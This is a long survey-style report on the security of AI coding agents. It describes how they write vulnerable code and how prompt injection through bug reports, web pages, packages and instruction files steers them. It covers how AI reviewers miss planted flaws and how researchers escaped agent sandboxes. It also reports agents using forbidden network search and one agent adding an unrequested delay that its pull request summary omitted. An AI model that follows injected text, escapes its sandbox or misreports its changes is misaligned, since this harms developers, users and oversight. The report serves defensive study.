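That benchmark, from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), measures how often agents write vulnerable code when nobody is trying to make them do so. The researchers started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and removed the code that had contained them. For each vulnerability, they set three tasks: filling in the missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

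The six agents, all running on leading models of 2026, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. These ranges imply that at least 65% of every agent's working solutions failed the security tests. Taking more steps did not make the code more secure. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy, such as who should be allowed to do what.

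*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure for C and C++. Its 105 tasks recreate the situations in which human developers introduced vulnerabilities into 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure for 23.8% of the tasks.

Both benchmarks consist entirely of tasks on which at least one human programmer had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones. Routine bug fixes leave less room for such mistakes, and one of Peng and colleagues' agents made them in only about 5% of its passing patches for clean issues. The rate for everyday work probably lies between that figure and the benchmark rates, and depends on how much of the work involves security.

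Even the lower rate would hide an attack well. Let a be the share of patches in which an attacker tries to plant a flaw, s the share of those attempts that succeed, and u the share of all other patches that contain an accidental flaw. The share of flawed patches that come from an attack is then

a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × u).

Suppose that attackers target one patch in 10,000, half of their attempts succeed, and 5% of the other patches contain an accidental flaw. About one in a thousand flawed patches would then result from an attack, so a reviewer who finds a missing check would be right to assume the agent had made a mistake.

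Reviewers who reason this way will correct the line and move on. The flaw does not reach users, which matters most, but the hostile page or bug report remains in place, and another agent may read it the next day. Investigating every flaw as a possible attack would not work either, because nearly all the investigations would find nothing. The Minnesota ban showed how a false accusation can take up a project's time and damage relations with honest contributors.

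### What an AI reviewer adds

A language model can check every patch for security problems as soon as it arrives, including the long and dull ones, without anyone having to remember to ask. In the experiment with 51 hostile reports, GitHub Copilot's comments contained a security hint for 58% of the patches, though most of the hints were not in a form that would have stopped a merge. AI reviewers help, but unevenly, and how they fail matters more here than their average score.

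Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for patches that passed functional checks but were insecure. They ran seven agent systems on tasks that called for secure code or for repairs to known vulnerabilities. Four of the systems divided the work among several copies of a model with different roles. In 1,030 runs, the researchers confirmed 170 such patches. The agent left out a necessary protection in almost half of them, introduced a new vulnerability in 31%, and provided inadequate protection in the rest. One agent was supposed to stop users from running their own commands on the server. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless input.

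In the confirmed cases, model-based reviewers had failed to intercept the flaw. This doesn't give a detection rate, because the study selected patches that had got through, and the 170 exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed. All the systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models are much better at reading code. Different agent systems running on the same model wrote similar insecure solutions, a finding that is less likely to be out of date. Bai and colleagues suggest that the shared model, prompts or tasks may be responsible. If the model is the reason, a reviewer running on it may accept the flaw for the same reason that the coding agent wrote it.

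Prompt injection creates a further problem when the reviewer reads the same text as the agent that wrote the patch. A reviewer checking a repair agent's patch has to read the bug report to know what the patch was supposed to do. In the Django case, a reviewer that accepted the hostile report as the requirements would have found that the patch met them, even without a hidden instruction to the reviewer. SICA's reviewers made a comparable error when they judged a change by the poisoned practice tasks. An attacker can also address the reviewer directly, as in the hidden attacks on GitHub that tried to forge an agent's verdict.

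However, withholding the report also deprives the reviewer of clues. The models that Trad and colleagues tested as detectors did better when they could also read the issue. But those models knew that they were looking for attacks, whereas an ordinary reviewer asks whether the patch resolves the issue. The hostile text may therefore help a reviewer that checks it for signs of an attack but mislead one that treats it as a specification.

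Two models could share the review. One would see only the patch and the existing code, and describe every protection that the patch removes or weakens. The other would read the report and judge whether an outsider had a good reason to ask for that change. Using models from different developers would reduce the risk that both miss the same problem. This arrangement follows from the results but would need testing, and a person would still have to settle disagreements between the models.

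### Ways to make review find more

Human review does stop attacks, although there is a strong case against relying on it. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only "luck and manual review" stopped the known attempts to slip backdoors into widely used open-source projects. Projects can also do a good deal to make review more likely to catch an attack.

The easiest improvement is to ask explicitly for a security review. In the 2022 experiment, a short instruction raised detection from 3% to 46% for one flaw and from 21% to 61% for the other. No checklist, tool or training in either experiment had nearly as large an effect. The effect may be smaller in practice, because participants received the instruction once, just before a single review. A maintainer who sees the same reminder on every pull request may soon stop noticing it. Making the request only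 for patches that touch logins, permissions, cryptography or network connections would keep it unusual.

Small changes should help by giving reviewers more time for each line. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, though careful reviewers may both take longer and find more. Keeping changes small is not enough, however. Wu and Lu kept all their flawed kernel patches under five lines, and turning off a certificate check takes only one line. The greater benefit may be that an unrelated edit is easier to notice in a small change.

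A project can also require a named owner to approve changes to certain files before anyone merges them. Experience seems to matter. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code often, or who said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming, found more of the flaws. While preparing the 2022 experiment, the researchers showed the change to two security engineers. Both found both flaws, which is much better than the average participant did, though two people are too small a sample to prove much. An owner also knows the project's unstated policies, such as which users may see which records, and agents broke this kind of rule most often in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. The approval requirement protects only the listed files, so a function that fetches web pages may have no owner if nobody thought of it as sensitive. It also depends on an honest owner, which XZ Utils did not have.

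After the Minnesota affair, the advisory board recommended that an experienced developer at the university review patches before they go to the kernel's maintainers, as many companies already do. Projects that receive agents' patches could require the same of the developers who run the agents. This would move some of the review work from volunteers to the people who benefit from the agent's speed, who can also more easily find out what the agent was reading.

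Of the measures discussed here, only tests that attack the running program do not depend on anyone's attention. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* inherited many tests that looked for certain text in the source code, and an agent could sometimes pass them by adding the right comment. Security experts rewrote these tests to carry out a known attack and observe what the program did. They kept a set of tests only if the vulnerable version of the program worked normally but failed the security test, and the corrected version passed everything. They also pasted the correct lines into the vulnerable code as comments and discarded any security test that the code then passed.

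A project can apply the same standard whenever it fixes a vulnerability, by adding a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Later patches that undo the fix will then fail the test, whether they come from a careless programmer, an agent that believed a hostile report, or an attacker. Existing tests stopped half of such patches in the 51-report experiment. The maintainers also need to keep patches from changing these tests. If the project has never had a particular kind of flaw, there is no earlier attack to repeat, so somebody has to imagine one.

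## Sandbox rules and network isolation in current coding agents

Network rules can limit whose text a coding agent reads while it works, so they can act earlier than reviewers and tests, which examine what the agent has already written. Most makers of coding agents now offer such rules, mainly to stop stolen data from leaving the machine. They do much less to control text that arrives by other routes, such as bug reports.

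### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

The chip maker NVIDIA has an AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. Its January 2026 guidance, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, lists three mandatory controls:

- Limit outgoing connections to known destinations. An attacker who has taken over an agent needs a connection to send out keys and source code, or to operate the machine remotely.
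- Block writes outside the workspace. Some files there run automatically when the user opens a terminal, and others determine where programs send data.
- Block writes to the configuration files of coding tools, wherever they are. These files can define commands that a tool runs by itself, often outside the sandbox. A poisoned one in a repository can affect everyone who copies the project.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because an agent's own software can inspect a command before it runs but cannot monitor what the command's subprocesses do afterwards. The company would let users approve most actions outside the limits case by case, but would never save an approval, since an attacker could exploit it later. The agent could not change configuration files even with approval, so users would have to edit them by hand.

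None of these controls checks the code the agent writes. NVIDIA leaves out the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output, which it says "are treated as user-level responsibilities".

The rule on configuration files comes closest to protecting output integrity. It covers files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which hold a project's standing instructions to agents and so influence all the code agents write there. Current products only partly follow this rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cannot write to the folders that hold its settings and Git's records. Claude Code's sandbox also protects settings, skills and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). But neither company lists the project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md among the protected files, perhaps because developers often want an agent to update them.

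### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

Configuration files were a weak point in several products. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July series from Pillar Security, reported seven findings in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent wrote a file that its rules allowed it to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file.

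The researchers describe four kinds of failure:

- Some sandboxes allow everything except a list of known dangers, and an operating system has too many features for such a list to be complete.
- Project settings can contain commands, which an editor or another tool then runs outside the sandbox.
- A list of safe commands may go by the command's name, although the same command can do harm when it runs with different options.
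- A privileged background service outside the sandbox may do things for the agent that the agent cannot do itself.

Cursor fixed the three weaknesses that affected only its product. OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid the researchers a reward. Fixes are also out for a weakness shared by Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Google did so because an attacker would first have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a malicious repository. That is not very reassuring, because developers often open projects written by strangers. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the Antigravity weaknesses.

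Pillar sells a product that records which files an agent wrote and which programs later used them, so it benefits if customers think sandboxes are insufficient. Still, the vendors' fixes and OpenAI's reward are good evidence that the weaknesses were real.

The harm in these cases is to the developer's machine. A vendor can prevent it by blocking writes to a particular settings file, or by requiring approval before the outside program runs anything. Source code is also run later outside the sandbox, but a coding agent has to be able to write it. Even with all seven weaknesses fixed, an agent could still write the function that accepts any certificate, which would harm the product's users.

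### Network settings in current products

| Product | What the agent's commands can reach by default | What users can restrict | What these restrictions do not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Nothing | Domains and types of request | The web search tool |
| Codex cloud | Nothing, once setup has finished | Domains and types of request | Setup scripts |
| Claude Code on the user's machine, with the sandbox on | Nothing until someone approves a domain | Domains | Built-in fetch and search tools, and some helper programs |
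| Claude Code cloud | Package registries and other listed sites | Domains | GitHub traffic and connectors to other services |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, package registries and other listed sites | Domains and individual web addresses | Setup steps and some helper programs |

Users could easily misread local Codex's network access setting for commands, which lets those commands reach any server when turned on. To limit them to certain domains, users must also turn on a separate proxy, whose list of allowed domains starts empty. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a limited mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which ask a server for information. It blocks types such as POST, which programs normally use to send data.

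Codex cloud runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access to install what the project needs, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI also removes the user's secrets before the agent starts. Users who turn on internet access for the agent can choose a ready-made list of about 70 domains, which includes all of GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge. They can also limit requests to the same three types as in local Codex. This limit protects secrets better than it protects code, because the agent can still download a hostile page with a GET request. Some data can still leak, since a GET request can carry it out in the web address.

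Claude Code's proxy checks a server's name but by default does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish one page from another on an allowed site, or reading from sending over an encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its destination and reach servers that are not allowed. When a command needs a new domain, the user can approve it for the session or choose not to be asked again. Choosing not to be asked again saves a permission rule that also lets the fetch tool read pages from that domain. NVIDIA advises against this kind of lasting approval. In auto mode, a separate model decides instead of the user. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox.

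Claude Code's cloud version can by default access package registries and other listed sites. Requests to GitHub's API go through a separate proxy, which allows access only to the repositories attached to the session. But Anthropic notes that the default list includes the server that supplies individual files from public repositories, so an agent can still read public files from repositories that aren't attached.

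GitHub's cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default. A rule can allow a whole domain or only one section of a website. The firewall does not cover setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, and GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get past it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that since April 2026 a company has been able to impose one policy on all its repositories, though each repository's own settings apply by default.

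When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that made the request. This warning is one of the few signs a reviewer gets of what happened while the agent was working. GitHub adds no warning when the agent reads a hostile page on an allowed site.

According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the company's cloud agent has internet access by default and runs all terminal commands automatically, but users and teams can limit which domains it can access.

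GitHub and Anthropic warn about network access mainly because of the risk of data theft. OpenAI also warns that prompt injection can "introduce vulnerable code" and tells users to always review the agent's output and work log.

### Which channels isolation closes

| Channel | Does cutting off the commands' network access close it? | What else can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Live web pages | Yes for commands, but a built-in fetch tool needs its own rule | Allowing single sections of a site |
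| Search results from the provider | No | Turning search off or limiting its domains |
| Issue text | No | Having a person choose the issues |
| Repository files | No | Reviewing outsiders' changes to them |
| Installed packages | Only if setup is offline too | Using fixed versions that someone has checked |

A domain rule controls which server a command may contact, but not who wrote the text on that server. An attacker may have to break into a library's official documentation site, or get an edit accepted there, to reach an agent through it, but only needs an account to reach one through GitHub. A rule that allows only one section of a site can exclude areas where anyone can post, but it would not help in the certificate example, where the outsider had altered the documentation page itself.

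Search results reach the agent by a different route because the provider's servers fetch or store the pages. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. An attacker therefore can't change a page just before the agent reads it, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Search has its own list of allowed domains. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, calls this list the most effective defence against injection through search, but the example list includes GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post.

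Turning search off can also be harder than it looks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran Codex with its built-in search disabled, in a container that could contact only the model's service. A second search tool, which came with Codex's connected apps, still worked, evidently because its results came through that service, which Codex needs in order to run. The researchers found attempts to use this tool in the logs of 15 of 8,424 task runs (0.18%). They discarded the affected groups of runs and turned the apps off. Attempts might well be more common in ordinary programming, since about three quarters of these runs were puzzles and mazes, with little to look up.

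Issue text is normally part of the task, so the agent receives it whatever the network settings. GitHub's firewall also always allows connections to the hosts that its agent uses to work with GitHub. Removing hidden comments stops concealed instructions, but not a visible request to relax a security check. A project can have a person choose which issues go to the agent, though this takes up some of the time that automatic repair was supposed to save.

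Repository files are in the workspace before the agent starts, and they may include text from anyone whose contribution the project has accepted. Agents tend to follow instruction files even when something seems wrong. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on instruction files that conflicted with the project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices, and Claude Code often acknowledged the conflict. The instructions were outdated, not hostile, so this figure is not an attack success rate.

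Packages usually arrive during setup, when the network is open. Most default allowlists include the registries that supply them, but as the security company PromptArmor points out, anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm. An agent that resists an attack through one channel may still be vulnerable through another. In an October 2025 post, NVIDIA described how Cursor's agent blocked an attack through a GitHub issue but then installed a malicious package from a pull request.

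A malicious package can also lead an agent to make changes to the product that the user didn't request. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the red team wrote such a package and added it to a small program in Codex cloud. Setup downloaded the package, and the agent then worked without internet access. A user asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the package's code wrote an instruction file into the project. Codex followed the instructions and added a five-minute delay, which the pull request summary did not mention.

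NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a malicious package, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since such a package can already run its own code. However, deleting the package removes only the package's code, and any change the agent made to the project's own source stays until somebody notices it. The test was a single demonstration with a mid-2025 agent, so it gives no success rate and current models may behave differently.

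### Why a closed network cannot vet text

If the sandbox blocks outgoing connections, an attempt to steal a key fails even when the model follows every instruction in the hostile text. Anthropic bases on this its claim that sandboxing ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The claim is reasonable for the user's keys and files, within the sandbox's stated limits. But an attacker who gets the model to plant a flaw in the code doesn't need a connection, because the developer delivers the flaw by merging the patch and releasing the product.

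A proxy that decrypted traffic could also scan incoming pages for attacks. Models that screened bug reports for hostile ones had the same task, and the best of them missed more than half of the hostile reports. A page about test servers may recommend turning off certificate checks for good reasons, and an attacker can copy that advice word for word onto a page about something else. To detect whether the advice was dangerous, the proxy would need information about what the agent was building. It would also miss any attack that was already in the task or the workspace.

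### What agents lose without current documentation

A language model is trained only on software that existed when its developers collected the training data. Schmid and McDonald (2026) measured how this affects code for Google's Gemini service in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*. They gave Gemini models 117 prompts, with and without a "skill". The skill was a short guide to the current models and libraries, with sample code and links to the documentation. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the skill raised the pass rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 28.2% to 96.6%.

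The effect is very large, but the test measures only whether code uses the current library, and such code can still be wrong or insecure. The models with the skill also had extra instructions and a tool for downloading documentation, so the test does not show how much the downloads contributed. A developer could copy the guide into the workspace and leave the network closed.

Documentation made little difference for older software. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tested how well four models could operate eight established desktop applications, including Blender and GIMP, through their programming interfaces. With offline copies of the official documentation, the success rate rose by 1.4 percentage points for one model and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for the other three. The models had probably learned much about these applications in training.

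*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found something similar for generated descriptions of a project's own code. When the researchers withheld a module's source, a good description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. It did not help agents that could read the source. Together, these results suggest that isolation does little harm when the agent already knows the software or can read its code, but a lot when the software has changed since training. In that case isolation can also make the code less secure, because the agent may choose an old library version with known flaws.

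Comparing benchmark scores with and without web access would overstate how much network isolation lowers agents' performance, because agents with access can find the answers online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) examined 439 runs in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access, and found that 312 had fetched the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Of the scored runs that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. The researchers discarded all the online results and began enforcing the offline condition at the network level instead of only stating it in the prompt.

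*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing documentation, had the same problem. In an earlier version, 31% of runs retrieved the pull request that contained the answer. The benchmark now blocks internet access, though *DoGBench* acknowledges that such access can be valuable to these agents in ordinary use. A fair test of how much isolation reduces agents' performance would need new programming tasks with no published answers, which none of these studies used.

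### Reading in one agent and writing in another

A project can partly avoid this drawback by downloading the official documentation for the versions it uses, having someone check it, and giving the agent the offline copy. The copy stays the same if an attacker later alters the website, but it also misses any corrections. Schmid and McDonald raise a similar concern about skills, which users have to update by hand. Documentation inside an installed library is another good source, because anyone able to alter it could probably alter the library's code too.

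If a task needs the open web, developers can have one model read web content and another write the code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a strict version, the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, and the privileged model uses those labels to specify where an answer goes without seeing what it contains.

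If an agent plans its actions before it reads a web page, a hostile page cannot add an action, but it can still affect the planned ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses both points formally. In one of its examples, an agent plans to answer an attacker's email, and has a quarantined model write the reply using the email and a user's private notes. The email causes the model to quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends to the attacker as planned.

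The pattern is hard to apply to programming. An agent can copy an address into a form without interpreting it, but a model needs the content of the documentation to write a function. If developers let the quarantined model write the function, the hostile page influences the code directly. If they instead give the writing model a summary of the page, the summary might include a claim that, in the certificate example, the library requires certificate checking to be off for this kind of server. This looks like an ordinary technical fact, with no obvious sign that the writing model should reject it.

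Developers can limit what the reading model may pass on, for example to function names, argument names and version numbers. This keeps out long persuasive text, but if the model may also pass on the values of settings, a single word is enough to turn off a certificate check. It would be safer to take security settings only from the project's own rules, such as a rule that certificate checks always stay on. However, someone would have to anticipate each important setting, and the writing model would lose the worked examples that make documentation useful.

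The dual LLM pattern also depends on the user's request being safe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that a user may unknowingly paste in an attacker's text. A repair agent's request normally includes a stranger's bug report, so the quarantined model would have to read the report too. If the stranger asks the project to remove a security check that blocks legitimate pages, an accurate summary will repeat that request.

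## Provenance tracking: signed build records and labels on untrusted input

Input provenance is a record of which content, trusted or untrusted, influenced a coding agent's change. If an agent has to read a stranger's text to do its job, its developers can record that it did so and review the code it writes afterward more closely. Build provenance is a signed record of which source, builder and steps produced a released file. A file can have an accurate build record and still contain a planted flaw. Package registries already publish build provenance automatically, while input provenance exists mostly in research systems.

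### What a signed build record contains

A build record is a kind of attestation, a signed statement about a file. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for such statements. The statement's subject identifies the file by its name and its hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if they change. The predicate holds the claims about the file. A separate field gives the predicate's type, so the same format can hold a build record, a scan result or evidence of a code review.

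SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification for how projects should produce build records and how far users can rely on them. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the project built the package, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
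| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A platform that stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

From L2 upwards, the build platform signs the record, so a developer cannot simply write a false one. Many projects sign through Sigstore, a public service, so they do not have to guard a permanent key. When a release job runs on GitHub, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow file that defines the job. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token as proof of identity, and a public log permanently records the signature.

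The npm registry uses similar tokens to decide who may publish. With trusted publishing, available since July 2025, a maintainer names the repository and workflow that may release a package, and npm gives that workflow a credential that expires within minutes. GitHub lists PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the other registries that support it. Trusted publishing replaces long-lived tokens like the one somebody used to publish the altered version of Cline.

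### A true record of a flawed package

Suppose the project in the certificate example merges the function that accepts any certificate and releases it in version 2.4.0 of a package. The build record would contain roughly this:

| Field | Value | What a careful user can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The package, version 2.4.0, and its hash | The downloaded file has the same hash |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service | The project normally builds there |
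| Repository | The project's own repository | The package page links to the same one |
| Commit | The merge that added the function | The public history contains it |
| Branch | main | The project makes its releases from main |
| Workflow | The release job | The same job produced earlier versions |

Every value is true. A user who confirms all six has no reason to reject the package, because no field covers the documentation page the agent read. Adding a field would not be enough, because a build platform can record only what happens on the platform, and the agent read the page earlier, on the developer's machine. SLSA also explicitly doesn't cover code quality, including whether the people who wrote the source followed secure coding practices.

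Version 1.2 of the specification added a Source Track, which comes closer. It covers whether the project protected the branch, whether a commit met the review requirements, and which accounts took part. A planted flaw fails SLSA's definition of source integrity, which requires the source to represent the producer's intent, but the track's evidence covers only the process. In the example, the branch was protected, a colleague approved the patch, and both accounts belonged to the right people.

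According to SLSA, a repository's owner defines the expected process. An owner could therefore require a security review of any change that an agent made after reading outside text. To enforce this rule, the project would need a record of what the agent had read.

### Malicious packages with valid records

Attackers published several malicious npm packages with valid build records in 2026. In each case, some detail was true but unexpected, and checking it could have triggered a warning.

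On 11 May, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and their malware spread to more than 170 packages. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers' code entered the release job through stored files that the job shared with a less protected one. The code then used the release job's identity to sign and publish packages. The resulting attestations correctly identified the builder, the repository and the workflow.

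npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, although some reports described these packages as having L3 attestations. The isolation that L3 requires would have blocked this attack. The runs that published the packages also failed, because the job's tests caught a problem after publication. SLSA suggests alerting on any release from a failed run, which would have exposed the attack within minutes.

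More than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages followed on 1 June. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, describes how somebody used a maintainer's account to run a fake release job on temporary branches, some of which existed for about a second. The attacker never touched the main branch, which was properly protected. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. The attestation, in a public log, included the temporary branch's name, but nobody compared it with the branch Red Hat releases from. A company that sells related products published this early analysis on the day of the attack, and Proulx inferred npm's settings for these packages from what the attacker was able to do.

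An attack from 9 September would have passed a check on the branch too. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that somebody with control of a maintainer's account pushed malicious code to the main branch of a tool for AI agents and changed the release job to publish it. The malicious version was the latest one for about 36 minutes. Its attestation correctly identifies the attacker's commit. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, concluded that provenance shows where a project built a file, "not whether its source was honest". Requiring somebody else to approve each change might have helped, since the attacker could push straight to main.

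The package in the certificate example would pass all of these checks. Its release job succeeds, it comes from the main branch, and a second developer has approved the change.

### Comparisons that the software left out

Understanding a branch name takes some knowledge of the project, but software can compare two identifiers without it. In autumn 2026, researchers described two cases in which software had the right identifier but did not use it.

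Coding agents can install plugins, which are add-ons from online marketplaces. A marketplace may review a plugin and then pin it to the reviewed commit, so that agents install that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but did not verify that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute unreviewed code, and the agent would install it without any action by the user.

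According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the missing check takes one line, which compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to because it is retiring Gemini CLI. AIR has an interest in the matter, since it sells its own marketplace and says the flaw did not affect its customers, but two vendors' fixes are good evidence that the problem was real. The main danger is to the user's machine, but a substituted plugin could also affect the code an agent writes, because some plugins include coding guides that the agent follows.

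The npm case concerned trusted publishing. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that npm identified a trusted repository by its name alone. GitHub's token also includes the repository's permanent number, but npm did not check it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. The security company Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack only on packages it controlled, and does not know whether anyone else had used it.

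Such a release would have had a valid attestation that listed the attacker's repository. Because that repository had the expected name, a user who compared only names would also have accepted the release.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a change on 2 October. A publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours if nobody has used it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether older configurations received the same protection.

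Both repairs were possible because somebody had already established the correct value, a reviewed commit in one case and a repository number in the other. No such value exists for a web page that an agent opens while it works. Even a page that arrives exactly as its server sent it may contain text written by an outsider.

### Labels on what an agent reads

Information-flow control deals with this by labelling data by its source. Programmers have used a version called taint analysis since the 1970s. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes it as labelling outside data, tracking the label through the program, and raising an alarm if labelled data reaches a sensitive operation without passing through an approved cleaning step.

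In the two-label version of Biba's low-water-mark policy, trusted (T) and untrusted (U) data combine as follows:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

Before the agent acts, ordinary software checks the proposed action and its labels, then allows or refuses the action. An agent with access to a bank account might be allowed to pay an account number that its user typed, but not one from an email. Because the check does not depend on how the email is worded, it is much harder to evade than a filter that looks for suspicious text.

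CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, adds such labels to the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, sets out how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
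3. When the plan needs something from untrusted content, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result as a variable, with tags for its sources and for who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The dual LLM pattern still allows a hostile page to supply a bad value to a planned step, and the tags cover that case.

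*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents this as a complement to sandboxing. A sandbox that allows email allows every email, including one containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block a message based on where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because several of the language's features make it hard to tell in advance where data will go. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, so that developers can check a plan before it runs.

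FIDES, a Microsoft system presented by Costa and colleagues in 2025, gives every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels combine into one definite label. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that FIDES can also store a tool's output in a variable instead of showing it to the model. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, but it cannot base a decision on the contents without further secure processing. The conversation can therefore stay trusted even though the agent has handled untrusted data. FIDES uses fixed rules rather than a model's judgement to decide which tool calls may go ahead.

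Neither design handles the certificate example well. The agent has to use the page's information about the library, so the function it writes depends on the page and gets an untrusted label. If the policy stops the agent from saving the file, the developer gets no function, and if the policy allows the save, the flaw gets through. It would make more sense to let the agent save its work and keep the label attached until somebody decides whether to merge the patch.

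Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on a benchmark that has little in common with programming. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Its user tasks measure how much the rules interfere with ordinary work, and its injection tasks measure whether attacks succeed. In such settings, untrusted content often supplies a single argument, such as a recipient or an amount, which a policy can examine separately. None of the tasks involves writing a program, so the scores are a poor guide to how many bugs an agent could fix under the same rules.

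The researchers did not label the parts of nested data separately in these tests because the tasks did not need it. A patch would need separate labels, because it consists of files, functions and lines, and in the certificate example a single argument has a different origin from everything around it.

### When one page marks the whole patch

Let L₀ be the label of a conversation at the start, and let rₜ be whatever the agent reads at step t. Under a strict rule, the label afterwards is

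Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ ⊔ L(rₜ).

After the agent reads one untrusted page, the label stays at U for the rest of the session, and every line it writes afterward is also labeled U. A repair agent usually starts by reading a stranger's bug report, so its whole patch is labeled untrusted. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem over-tainting.

The strict rule is crude, but it is hard to track labels more precisely through a language model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes software that carries a label along whenever a program cuts, joins or copies a piece of text. The proposal is an untested sketch. It should work for ordinary code, but a language model does not copy its output from identifiable parts of the prompt. *Silent Egress* (2026) proposes marking web text as it arrives and passing the mark to any later tool call that the text influences. In practice,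 this requires a definition of "influences", and the only safe assumption is that everything in the prompt may have influenced everything the model wrote afterwards.

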